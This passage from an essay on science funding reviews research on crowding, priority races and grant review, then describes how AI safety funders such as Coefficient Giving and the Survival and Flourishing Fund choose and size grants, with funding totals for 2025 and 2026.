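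Azoulay and colleagues did not conclude that stars hold science back. The newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved effort out of other subfields, and nobody knows what those subfields lost. The increase in highly cited papers suggests that the move was worthwhile, although citations measure attention as well as value. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum, and the star may have done those subfields a lot of good earlier. In a new field, a dominant figure can help by getting everyone to use the same methods, so that researchers can build on each other's results.

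### Too many papers to read

A field may also become resistant to new ideas even if no one person dominates it. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed citations among 90 million papers from many disciplines. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become famous. They argue that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, while too many new ideas compete for attention at once.

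*Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist with over fifty years in the field, describes a similar change in immunology and also attributes it to an overload of information. The paper is a personal account and doesn't test this explanation. Researchers may also keep citing a classic paper out of courtesy long after they have moved on to other ideas, so the list of most-cited papers may change more slowly than the science.

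### What the runner-up loses

In defending the priority rule, Strevens assumes that a scientist who finishes second gets almost nothing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured what the runner-up gets in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive usually keeps a structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper is about to appear. If two teams deposit the same structure before either is released, they must have finished the work independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

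The losing paper got 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or about 44 of every 100 the two received together. Most of the gap was due to where the papers were published. The losing paper was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and adjusting for the journal reduced the difference in citations to 4 percent.

The 56/44 split is close to even rather than winner-take-all, but we can't infer from it how severe crowding will be. It fits both a model in which rivals divide a fixed amount of credit and one in which each keeps full credit, and crowding can be much worse in the second. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many citations each paper would have received without a rival.

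Reputation affected how the citations were split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. Losing reduced citations to beginners' future work by 34 percent and to veterans' by 16 percent.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect in this situation.

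| | Researchers' average estimate | Figure from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, once the paper is submitted | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the citation penalty gives an expected loss of about 16 percent using researchers' estimates, but well under 1 percent using the actual figures. The survey's hypothetical case doesn't match the archive exactly, but researchers were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their estimates with the most similar real projects. Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that researchers "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

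According to Carmon and colleagues, fear of losing a race can spread researchers across more projects. If so, exaggerated fear might help a field, and reassuring researchers could increase crowding. But the figures come from races that both teams finished. Teams that learned of a rival's paper after collecting data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that learned later. They often added further structures or more analysis of what the protein does, so some of the apparent duplication became new work.

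### What haste does to quality

Fear of rivals also does harm, which Hill and Stein (2025) estimated in *Race to the Bottom* using 20,434 structures from the same archive. They defined a structure's potential as the number of citations they predicted it would attract, based only on what a researcher could have known before starting. The archive also records how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality.

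Protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and their teams finished them more than two months sooner. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, so scientists did less careful work on the proteins they thought were more important.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics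 groups may feel some competition too.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, telling some to assume they had a likely rival and others to assume they had none. Those told to assume a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing a project, compared with 17 months for the others. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, though people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip them.

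Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality by solving the same structure again, but this normally takes an entirely new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and the range is wider if the cost of an experiment is less certain. These repeat experiments don't fit a simple definition of duplication, because they improve on the first experiment but would have been unnecessary if the first team had taken a few more months. But a rough structure is enough for some purposes, and other scientists got to use it sooner.

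### Choosing proposals and dividing grants

A funder who wants to correct crowding has to recognise good proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications under conditions modelled on NIH review. Scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

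All 25 applications in that study had eventually won funding, so the sample contained no clearly weak ones and can't show that reviewers do no better than a lottery overall. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used the full range of submissions from two review systems to show that reviewers can be good at separating strong proposals from weak ones and still show no measurable agreement within the strong group. Suppose a panel can reliably pick the best 25 of 100 proposals but ranks those 25 at random. The random ranking does little harm if the panel has money for 40 proposals, because all 25 get funded, but if it has money for only ten, luck decides which of the 25 get it.

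Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. Most of the arguments favoured spreading the money more widely, and much of the empirical work found constant or diminishing returns to larger grants. If returns diminish, extra money tends to achieve more in a small grant than in a large one, which favours moving some money from the largest grants to smaller ones.

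Such studies usually count papers and citations, which may miss the results that large grants are meant to produce. They also look at concentration among people and groups rather than topics, and thirty recipients of small grants could all want to work on the same topic.

### What carries over to a young field

Most of this evidence comes from large, established sciences with powerful journals, whereas AI safety is a young field of roughly a thousand people. The results on canonical papers are the least likely to apply, because they depend on fields producing more papers than anyone can follow. They may still apply to AI safety researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, where their papers compete for attention with an enormous literature.

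The small size of AI safety is less of an obstacle to applying the work on star scientists. The subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied had a median of only 58 papers at the time of the star's death, and a single line of AI safety research can be as large. The increase after a star's death also depended on a big supply of outsiders, which machine learning could provide. Funding is a bigger difference, because NIH money comes through many panels on which the stars seldom sat. In a field with few funders, a prominent researcher whom those funders consult could block newcomers more directly, and the study provides little evidence about this.

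AI safety researchers probably need less money than biologists to switch topics. Many are early in their careers, and few have a laboratory equipped for only one problem. Funders can also recruit newcomers who have not yet chosen a topic and so have less to give up. However, Myers's estimates come from scientists moving to slightly different topics, and a change of approach in AI safety may be a much larger step. Someone who thinks an approach is hopeless might not take it up for any amount a funder would pay.

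The penalty for finishing second is probably smaller in AI safety, because most of that penalty came from journals and AI safety researchers often publish outside them. They also tend to share early results, whereas 80 percent of structural biologists in a survey by Hill and Stein said they rarely or never circulated preprints. Companies that keep some of their safety research private are more likely to race each other without knowing it.

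Hill and Stein note that their model depends on researchers agreeing on which projects are important and recognising them in advance. AI safety researchers often disagree about this, which should reduce racing overall. Where they agree, as they might about a popular method or a well-known benchmark, the incentive to rush remains. Hasty work would also be harder to detect than in structural biology, because AI safety has no general measure of quality like the fit between a protein structure and its data.

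Low agreement among reviewers could be a greater problem in AI safety than at the NIH, because applicants often have short track records and a small field has fewer qualified reviewers whose scores a funder could average. The tendency to write about familiar topics probably exists in AI safety too, since it doesn't require a large or old field, but it would be much harder to measure. Geneticists could find neglected genes because they had a list of all the genes, which nobody has for the possible approaches to AI safety.

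## How funders decide what to support

A funder can correct crowding only if it hears about neglected work and can tell whether the work is good. Some AI safety funders employ staff to investigate each grant. Others let outside evaluators allocate their money, or invite anyone to apply and comment in public.

### Staff investigations and calls for proposals

According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications. A staff member, the primary investigator, looks into a project and recommends a grant, which a colleague then approves. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, and the foundation can rule out whole subjects. For example, staff were once interested in research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

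Coefficient Giving sped up this procedure in 2026. It shortened its investigations, cut steps that caused delay, and now typically requires active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

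Requiring fewer approvals helps unusual proposals, good or bad. Suppose each person who must approve a grant independently has a 70 percent chance of liking a good but odd proposal and a 30 percent chance of liking a bad one. If four people must agree, the good proposal gets through 24 percent of the time and the bad one less than 1 percent. If two must agree, the figures are 49 and 9 percent. Colleagues who share a strategy aren't really independent, and the typical error of staff investigation is a blind spot that the whole team shares, so a third or fourth approval would probably catch fewer mistakes than in this example.

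Staff also know their existing grantees best, which favours renewals. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. Giving good teams larger grants is reasonable if they can grow without becoming less productive, but a team that nobody at the funder has met has no comparable way to get funding.

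A request for proposals gives people the funder doesn't know a better chance. The funder names topics, anyone may apply, and staff choose among the applications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed research areas drawn up with technical advisers. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months, with grants ranging from quick funding for access to AI models to seed money for new organisations. It encouraged even people who had barely thought about the topics to apply.

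Governments also use calls for proposals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round of its Alignment Project. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and announced 60 grantees. A short first stage spares most unsuccessful applicants the work of writing a full proposal, but reviewers reject about seven in eight applications on limited information.

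Whoever writes a call for proposals chooses its topics, so a call can reach new people and still repeat the funder's mistakes about which topics to support. Researchers can also redescribe their existing work to fit the listed topics.

### Finding founders

Sometimes nobody applies to do what the funder wants. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, said in May 2026 that his team had been shifting towards proactive grantmaking for this reason. Its staff identify a gap, look for a strong founder and help that person start an organisation quickly. To free staff for this, the team closed one of its calls for proposals, although Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people for both. The closed call was probably the one for AI governance, which the grants database Granted AI lists as closing on 25 January 2026.

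Muehlhauser wanted someone to start projects such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He also wanted better ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened the search to the public with Project Tailwind, which includes a list of initiatives the funder wants to support. Would-be founders submit an expression of interest, for which there is no deadline, and a filter automatically removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. According to Manifund, funding starts at $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest projects, rises to $20 million for the next stage, and can exceed $200 million for organisations ready to grow.

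This kind of grantmaking can fill gaps that an ordinary call for proposals leaves open, but it works best when the funder can describe the missing project in advance. Staff would find it much easier to write a job description for running a company scorecard than for solving the problem Soares describes, in which alignment breaks down as a system's abilities increase.

Headhunting can also bias funders towards people their staff already know or know how to find. If Coefficient Giving recruits heavily from the leading AI companies, for example, it will get founders with similar experience and possibly similar opinions.

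### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has outsiders evaluate its grants part-time through a procedure called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and the fund's original donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, developed it, as the fund explains in *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

Evaluators read the applications and make enquiries. For each applicant they assess, they state how much good the first dollar would do and the total at which another dollar would do no good. They can also adjust how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls between those two points. They read each other's notes, discuss the applicants in a series of meetings and revise their numbers. The donor then does the same for the evaluators, stating how valuable it is to let each of them direct the first dollar, the next one and so on.

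Software hands out the money in steps of about $1,000. At each step, the money goes to the evaluator whom the donor values most at that point, and then to the applicant whom that evaluator values most. The software updates all the values before the next step.

Suppose two evaluators, Dana and Erik, are considering a hotline for whistleblowers and a mathematics group. They give the first dollar these values:

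| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics group | 0 | 8 |

Each positive value falls by 1 for every $10,000 the applicant receives, whoever directs it. The donor has $40,000 and trusts Dana and Erik equally, so each directs $20,000. Dana gives hers to the hotline and Erik gives his to the mathematics group.

A committee that averaged the two opinions would give the mathematics group nothing, because the hotline's average value starts at 8 and doesn't fall to 4, where the mathematics group's starts, until the hotline has received the whole $40,000.

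The split also depends on how much the donor trusts Dana and Erik. If the donor values the first dollar directed by Dana at 10 and by Erik at 8, and these values also fall by 1 for every $10,000 each directs, Dana directs $30,000 and Erik $10,000. Erik can't get more money for the mathematics group by exaggerating its merits, because his share depends on the donor's opinion of him.

Suppose the donor trusts them equally again, but Erik now values the first dollar to the hotline at 9. The hotline is his favourite, but he gives it only $5,000 and the mathematics group $15,000, because Dana already provides most of the money he wants the hotline to have.

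The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results are hard to interpret. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each recommendation by three groups of evaluators, called tracks. The Freedom Track was set up to look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to empower the disempowered. The Main Track covers both aims and many others. The fund also uses a simulated evaluator whose values are the average of everyone's.

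| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS (research programme) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GovAI (governance research) | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI (technical research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

The Main Track's evaluators may have given PIBBSS only $12,000 because they thought little of the organisation, or because they saw that the Freedom Track was already funding it.

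The S-process is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that excite everyone, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This helps good ideas get funded even if most people dislike them, which is important in a field with strong fashions, but it can help bad ideas too. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming enthusiastic about a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them will is 46 percent. Discussion between evaluators reduces this risk, and donors make the final decisions.

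The evaluators also come from a fairly small circle. Three of the six people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) evaluated applications again in 2025. Twelve people with different opinions can still overlook an applicant if none of them understands the applicant's work.

### Speculation grants

A full grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, so the fund also makes faster grants, called speculation grants. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant on their own, sometimes within a week.

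Applicants use the same form to apply for a speculator's grant and for the next full round. If a speculator approves $50,000 and the recommendation in the full round is $120,000, the applicant gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

The full round also determines how much the speculator can give away next time. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) gives the example of a speculator who starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. Evaluators in the next round judge the grant to be as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar did as much good as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how much to put into replenishing budgets, which in the example is three times the assessed value, or $99,000. The speculator's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the evaluators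 had valued the grant at $10,000, the budget would have shrunk to $180,000.

Speculators are rewarded for predicting what the next evaluators will like, which may differ from what will work. A speculator who foresees something the evaluators will miss loses budget by acting on it. The two groups do sometimes disagree. In the 2025 round, the Secure AI Project received $520,000 in speculation grants, but the evaluators recommended only $383,000.

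Speculators also strongly influence which applications get evaluated. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the full round, although an evaluator can occasionally add someone who has none. Evaluators must at least skim every application that has a grant, but they don't have to assess each one fully. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. The share of requests that speculators approve may be lower, since those they turn down rarely reach the evaluators. An applicant whom no speculator knows or understands may therefore get very little attention.

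### The 2026 round

Tallinn was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds, but Moskovitz joined him for the main round in 2026. Applications closed on 22 April and the fund announced its recommendations on 30 September. After revisions, the recommendations came to $63.13 million for 114 organisations, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. These totals were far from the fund's estimates.

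| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, 6 evaluators | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track, 3 evaluators | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track, 3 evaluators | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Simulated average | none given | $10.40 million |
| Total | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

So three people directed almost half the money. Something similar had happened in 2025, when the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, compared with the same estimated budget of $2–4 million. Evaluators may recommend any eligible application, even one meant for another track, and in 2025 only $1.11 million went to applications that aimed at freedom alone. The tracks' names and estimated budgets are therefore a poor guide to how the fund divides money between topics. That division depends a lot on whom the fund invites to evaluate and how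 much the donors trust them.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that helps to run the rounds, can decline to facilitate a grant that evaluators have recommended. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* describes how, in this round, the company asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants before deciding which to object to. The panel had no formal power, but the organisers admitted that earlier messages had wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants.

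Manifund reports that Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive, said the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go ahead. In October the fund withdrew its recommendation to John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable.

A second check on controversial grants makes sense when one enthusiast can fund a project. But the company invited organisations that it had already recommended for funding or worked with, and it particularly valued the opinions of those working in the same area as the proposed grant. The fund had recommended grants in 2025 to three of the four named members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. These organisations know the subject well, but they may also compete with the applicants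 for money and staff.

### Regranting and fast grants

In regranting, a donor gives selected individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. Speculators do something similar. On Manifund, applicants post proposals publicly and regrantors can fund them within days.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, combines regranting with a version of the S-process meant to be faster. Some of the people it invites can make grants immediately, and the next full round reimburses them from the first money it allocates to the same project. The organisers hope eventually to hold monthly rounds.

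Small grants now reach people much faster than a full S-process round does:

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund, run by a Manifund regrantor | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 | About 4 weeks |
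| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, recently longer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | About $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 | About 5 months in 2026 |

BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. Grants of this size can pay for pilot projects, but they can also spread money too thinly for recipients to finish anything, particularly where a line of work achieves nothing until several people take it up.

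*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which announced the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, defends early-stage grants. EA Funds expects most of them to yield little or nothing, and a few great successes to make up for the rest. That could justify a low success rate, provided someone notices the successes and gives them larger grants. BlueDot Impact offers to introduce its Seed Grant recipients to bigger funders for this purpose.

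The usual worry about regrantors is that they fund their friends. A regrantor deciding alone within a week will naturally rely on what they already know about an applicant. That knowledge may be accurate, but it doesn't help applicants they don't know. Adding regrantors extends this advantage to more applicants only if the new regrantors know different people. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators, at least six of whom had also been evaluators or speculators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

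### Open public rounds

In an open round, anyone can apply and much of the process is public. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced one in 2026 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. It called private giving by a few large funds the most effective way to support AI safety, but argued that small grants got the least attention and would benefit from a faster, more public approach.

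The organisers offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most applications were public, and anyone could comment on them. Three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, assessed the applications, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to regrant. The round received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6 percent, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, nearly three times as many as there was money to fund.

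If each applicant for the $1 million spent one working day on the form, the 548 who got nothing together spent more than two years of one person's working time. Some of that time wasn't wasted, since Lightcone Commons imports applications from the platform and other donors can read them there.

Public comments also create a risk of herding. Before the round, one reader warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognised, and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately first. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round. Reviewers with hundreds of applications to read will find it hard to ignore a familiar name, so an open process can still favour well-known people.

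Other open rounds have similar limits. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reported that the blogger Scott Alexander's general grants programme made 42 grants from 654 applications. The programme turned down some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them.

The Corrigibility Research Fund narrows its choices by supporting only one topic, corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. Max Harms manages the fund, which ran its first round by email and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. With prizes, the fund doesn't have to forecast which projects will succeed, but they don't help researchers who can't afford to work unpaid until they finish. A single-topic fund can keep a small topic alive even if large funders lose interest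 in it, but its manager never has to ask whether the next dollar would do more good in a different topic.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Every funding procedure needs people who can judge projects, and Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time. In his May 2026 appeal for applicants, Muehlhauser predicted that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He said that if his team hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

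Alexander found this hard to believe. He named, offhand, five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million even on Coefficient Giving's own assumptions: the AI testing groups METR, Apollo Research and Palisade Research, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who may not have long experience in AI safety, and that within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to organisations like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too difficult for temporary evaluators, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm and should stop. Alexander disclosed that he was sometimes one of those evaluators, and wrote in *Open Thread 428*, on his blog, that he would be helping the fund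 again that year.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation might lack money even if Coefficient Giving thinks well of it:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from its other grants.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
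- It may be waiting for staff to have time to investigate a renewal or expansion.

These reasons have different implications for misallocation. In the second case, the funder is acting correctly if the next dollar really would do more good elsewhere. The third and fourth are problems caused by having too few staff. The first is a problem caused by having one dominant funder, and hiring more people there won't remove it. Muehlhauser didn't say which reasons applied to the five organisations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the apparent shortage is a mistake. Another participant noted that almost all of these organisations had received money from Coefficient Giving, mostly within the past year.

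Muehlhauser also said the two funders were mostly doing different jobs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators choose among organisations that apply. His new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for missing projects, which usually takes far more time and knowledge than choosing among applicants. He was happy to support many of the fund's grantees himself, didn't know some of the others, and doubted a few because of specific information he had.

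This answers part of Alexander's dilemma. Giving more money to a well-known organisation can be easy even if finding a founder for a new one is hard. But it doesn't explain why the easier grants should wait. Temporary evaluators could handle some of them while permanent staff looked for founders. Coefficient Giving's quicker approvals and larger renewals in 2026 are another way to address the same problem.

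The shortage may also depend on whom funders are willing to hire. Alexander complained that appeals of this kind lead thousands of capable people to apply and then learn that the employer wanted someone much more senior. Muehlhauser replied that generalist jobs often suit recent graduates, but that his team can hire only so many of them before it needs more managers. He named four successful early-career hires, and another participant said that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline that May because it had too few applications. In September it said it was "hiring aggressively", but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles.

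### Evidence that any procedure chooses better

A comparison of results would help settle the argument between Alexander and Muehlhauser, but nobody appears to have published one. Muehlhauser says his colleagues have learned from more than a decade of watching what their grants achieved, and from private information about grantees. That experience may well improve their decisions, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

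The Survival and Flourishing Fund's scoring of speculators comes closest to a systematic test, but it compares one group's opinions with another's a few months later, before most projects have produced much. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would have supported with more money. Other donors can use the list to see where the evaluators think additional money should go, though the evaluators could be wrong.

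Outside evaluation is at an early stage. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund once it has a track record. The fund had not published any of its grants by November 2026, nearly three months after its launch. Its predecessor's last narrative grant report covered the period up to March 2024.

Even a good track record would be hard to interpret if most of the value comes from a few successes. Suppose 4 percent of the grants made under one procedure are great successes, compared with 2 percent under another. After 50 grants each, there is still a 39 percent chance that the worse procedure will have produced at least as many successes as the better one. Funders also differ in grant size and the kinds of applicant they attract, and they often fund the same organisations, so it would be unclear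 who deserved the credit.

Following up the applicants who just missed out would be more informative. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed many more projects than they could fund. If the organisers had drawn lots among projects of similar merit, they could later have compared the winners with the rest to see what the money achieved. The organisers would also have to fund a few projects that the reviewers had rejected to find out whether the reviewers chose well.

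## What grant records show about who pays and for what

Few funders have published evidence that their grants worked, but many publish lists of the grants. Manifund has combined these lists with funders' announcements and job postings to estimate how much the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety. The figures below date from November 2026.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
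|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
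| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Individual donors | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | Public donations and other funders | 1 | 4 |
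| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million in 2025, or 72 percent. For 2026 it expects to supply about $1 billion of $1.85 billion, or 54 percent. Its share would fall even though its giving would more than double, because the other funders together expect to give over five times as much as they did in 2025. To replace Coefficient Giving's money entirely, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did in 2025, and would have to give 2.2 times as much as they expect to in 2026.

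### How reliable the shares are

The 2025 figures include some money for causes other than AI. Coefficient Giving's total combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Leaving out the second fund lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 67 percent. Of the $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, about $29 million went to organisations working on AI, $2.6 million went to biosecurity, and the rest went to other causes, including fertility and forecasting. The AI figure could be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million because some organisations work on more than one cause.

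Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. This has little effect on the shares. Removing BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the table would only raise Coefficient Giving's 2026 share from 54 to 55 percent.

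The 2026 estimates are much less certain, because four organisations account for $650 million of the $852 million expected from funders other than Coefficient Giving:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.
- Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that it has since taken down.
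- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and that covers all its causes, including animal welfare.
- Astralis had raised a little over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year.

If these four give half of what the table expects, Coefficient Giving's share will be 65 percent, not much lower than in 2025.

Moskovitz's personal share is harder to work out. He supports Coefficient Giving through Good Ventures and also gives through other funds. In 2026 he provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion gives 56 percent of the total, but some of that $1 billion comes from other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), donors other than Good Ventures supplied over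 $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all causes. If they also supply a fifth of its AI safety money, Moskovitz and Tuna's share is about 45 percent.

When Manifund first compiled its figures in July 2026, it noted that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

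### The move to very large grants

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means training people and creating institutions for them to work in. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August alone. Its chief executive had written in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some staff would be busy creating organisations that could absorb more money later.

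Three grants explain much of the growth. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI bring the total to about $300 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood had previously been running on a $36 million grant from the same funder. The three new grants cover several years, so annual totals exaggerate how much the recipients can spend at once. Epoch's grant, for example, comes to about $23 million a year.

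In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. The money for Resolution could have paid for another 200 grants of that size. If returns diminish as a team grows, the smaller grants might have achieved more in total. But 200 more good projects may not have existed, and Coefficient Giving has too few staff to investigate that many easily. Resolution can also divide its money among several lines of research, so one large grant doesn't necessarily fund only one idea.

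Meanwhile, one established source of small grants shrank sharply. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5–6 million annually. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. BlueDot Impact began making small grants in large numbers in 2026, so newcomers had far fewer small grants available from these two sources for roughly a year, even though total funding in the field was rising.

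### What the money pays for

The research this money supports is much harder to identify. Funders' published totals allow only a rough breakdown of the $566 million given in 2025.

| Funder and purpose | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | 157 | 28% |
| Coefficient Giving, security and field-building | 194 | 34% |
| Coefficient Giving, everything else | 58 | 10% |
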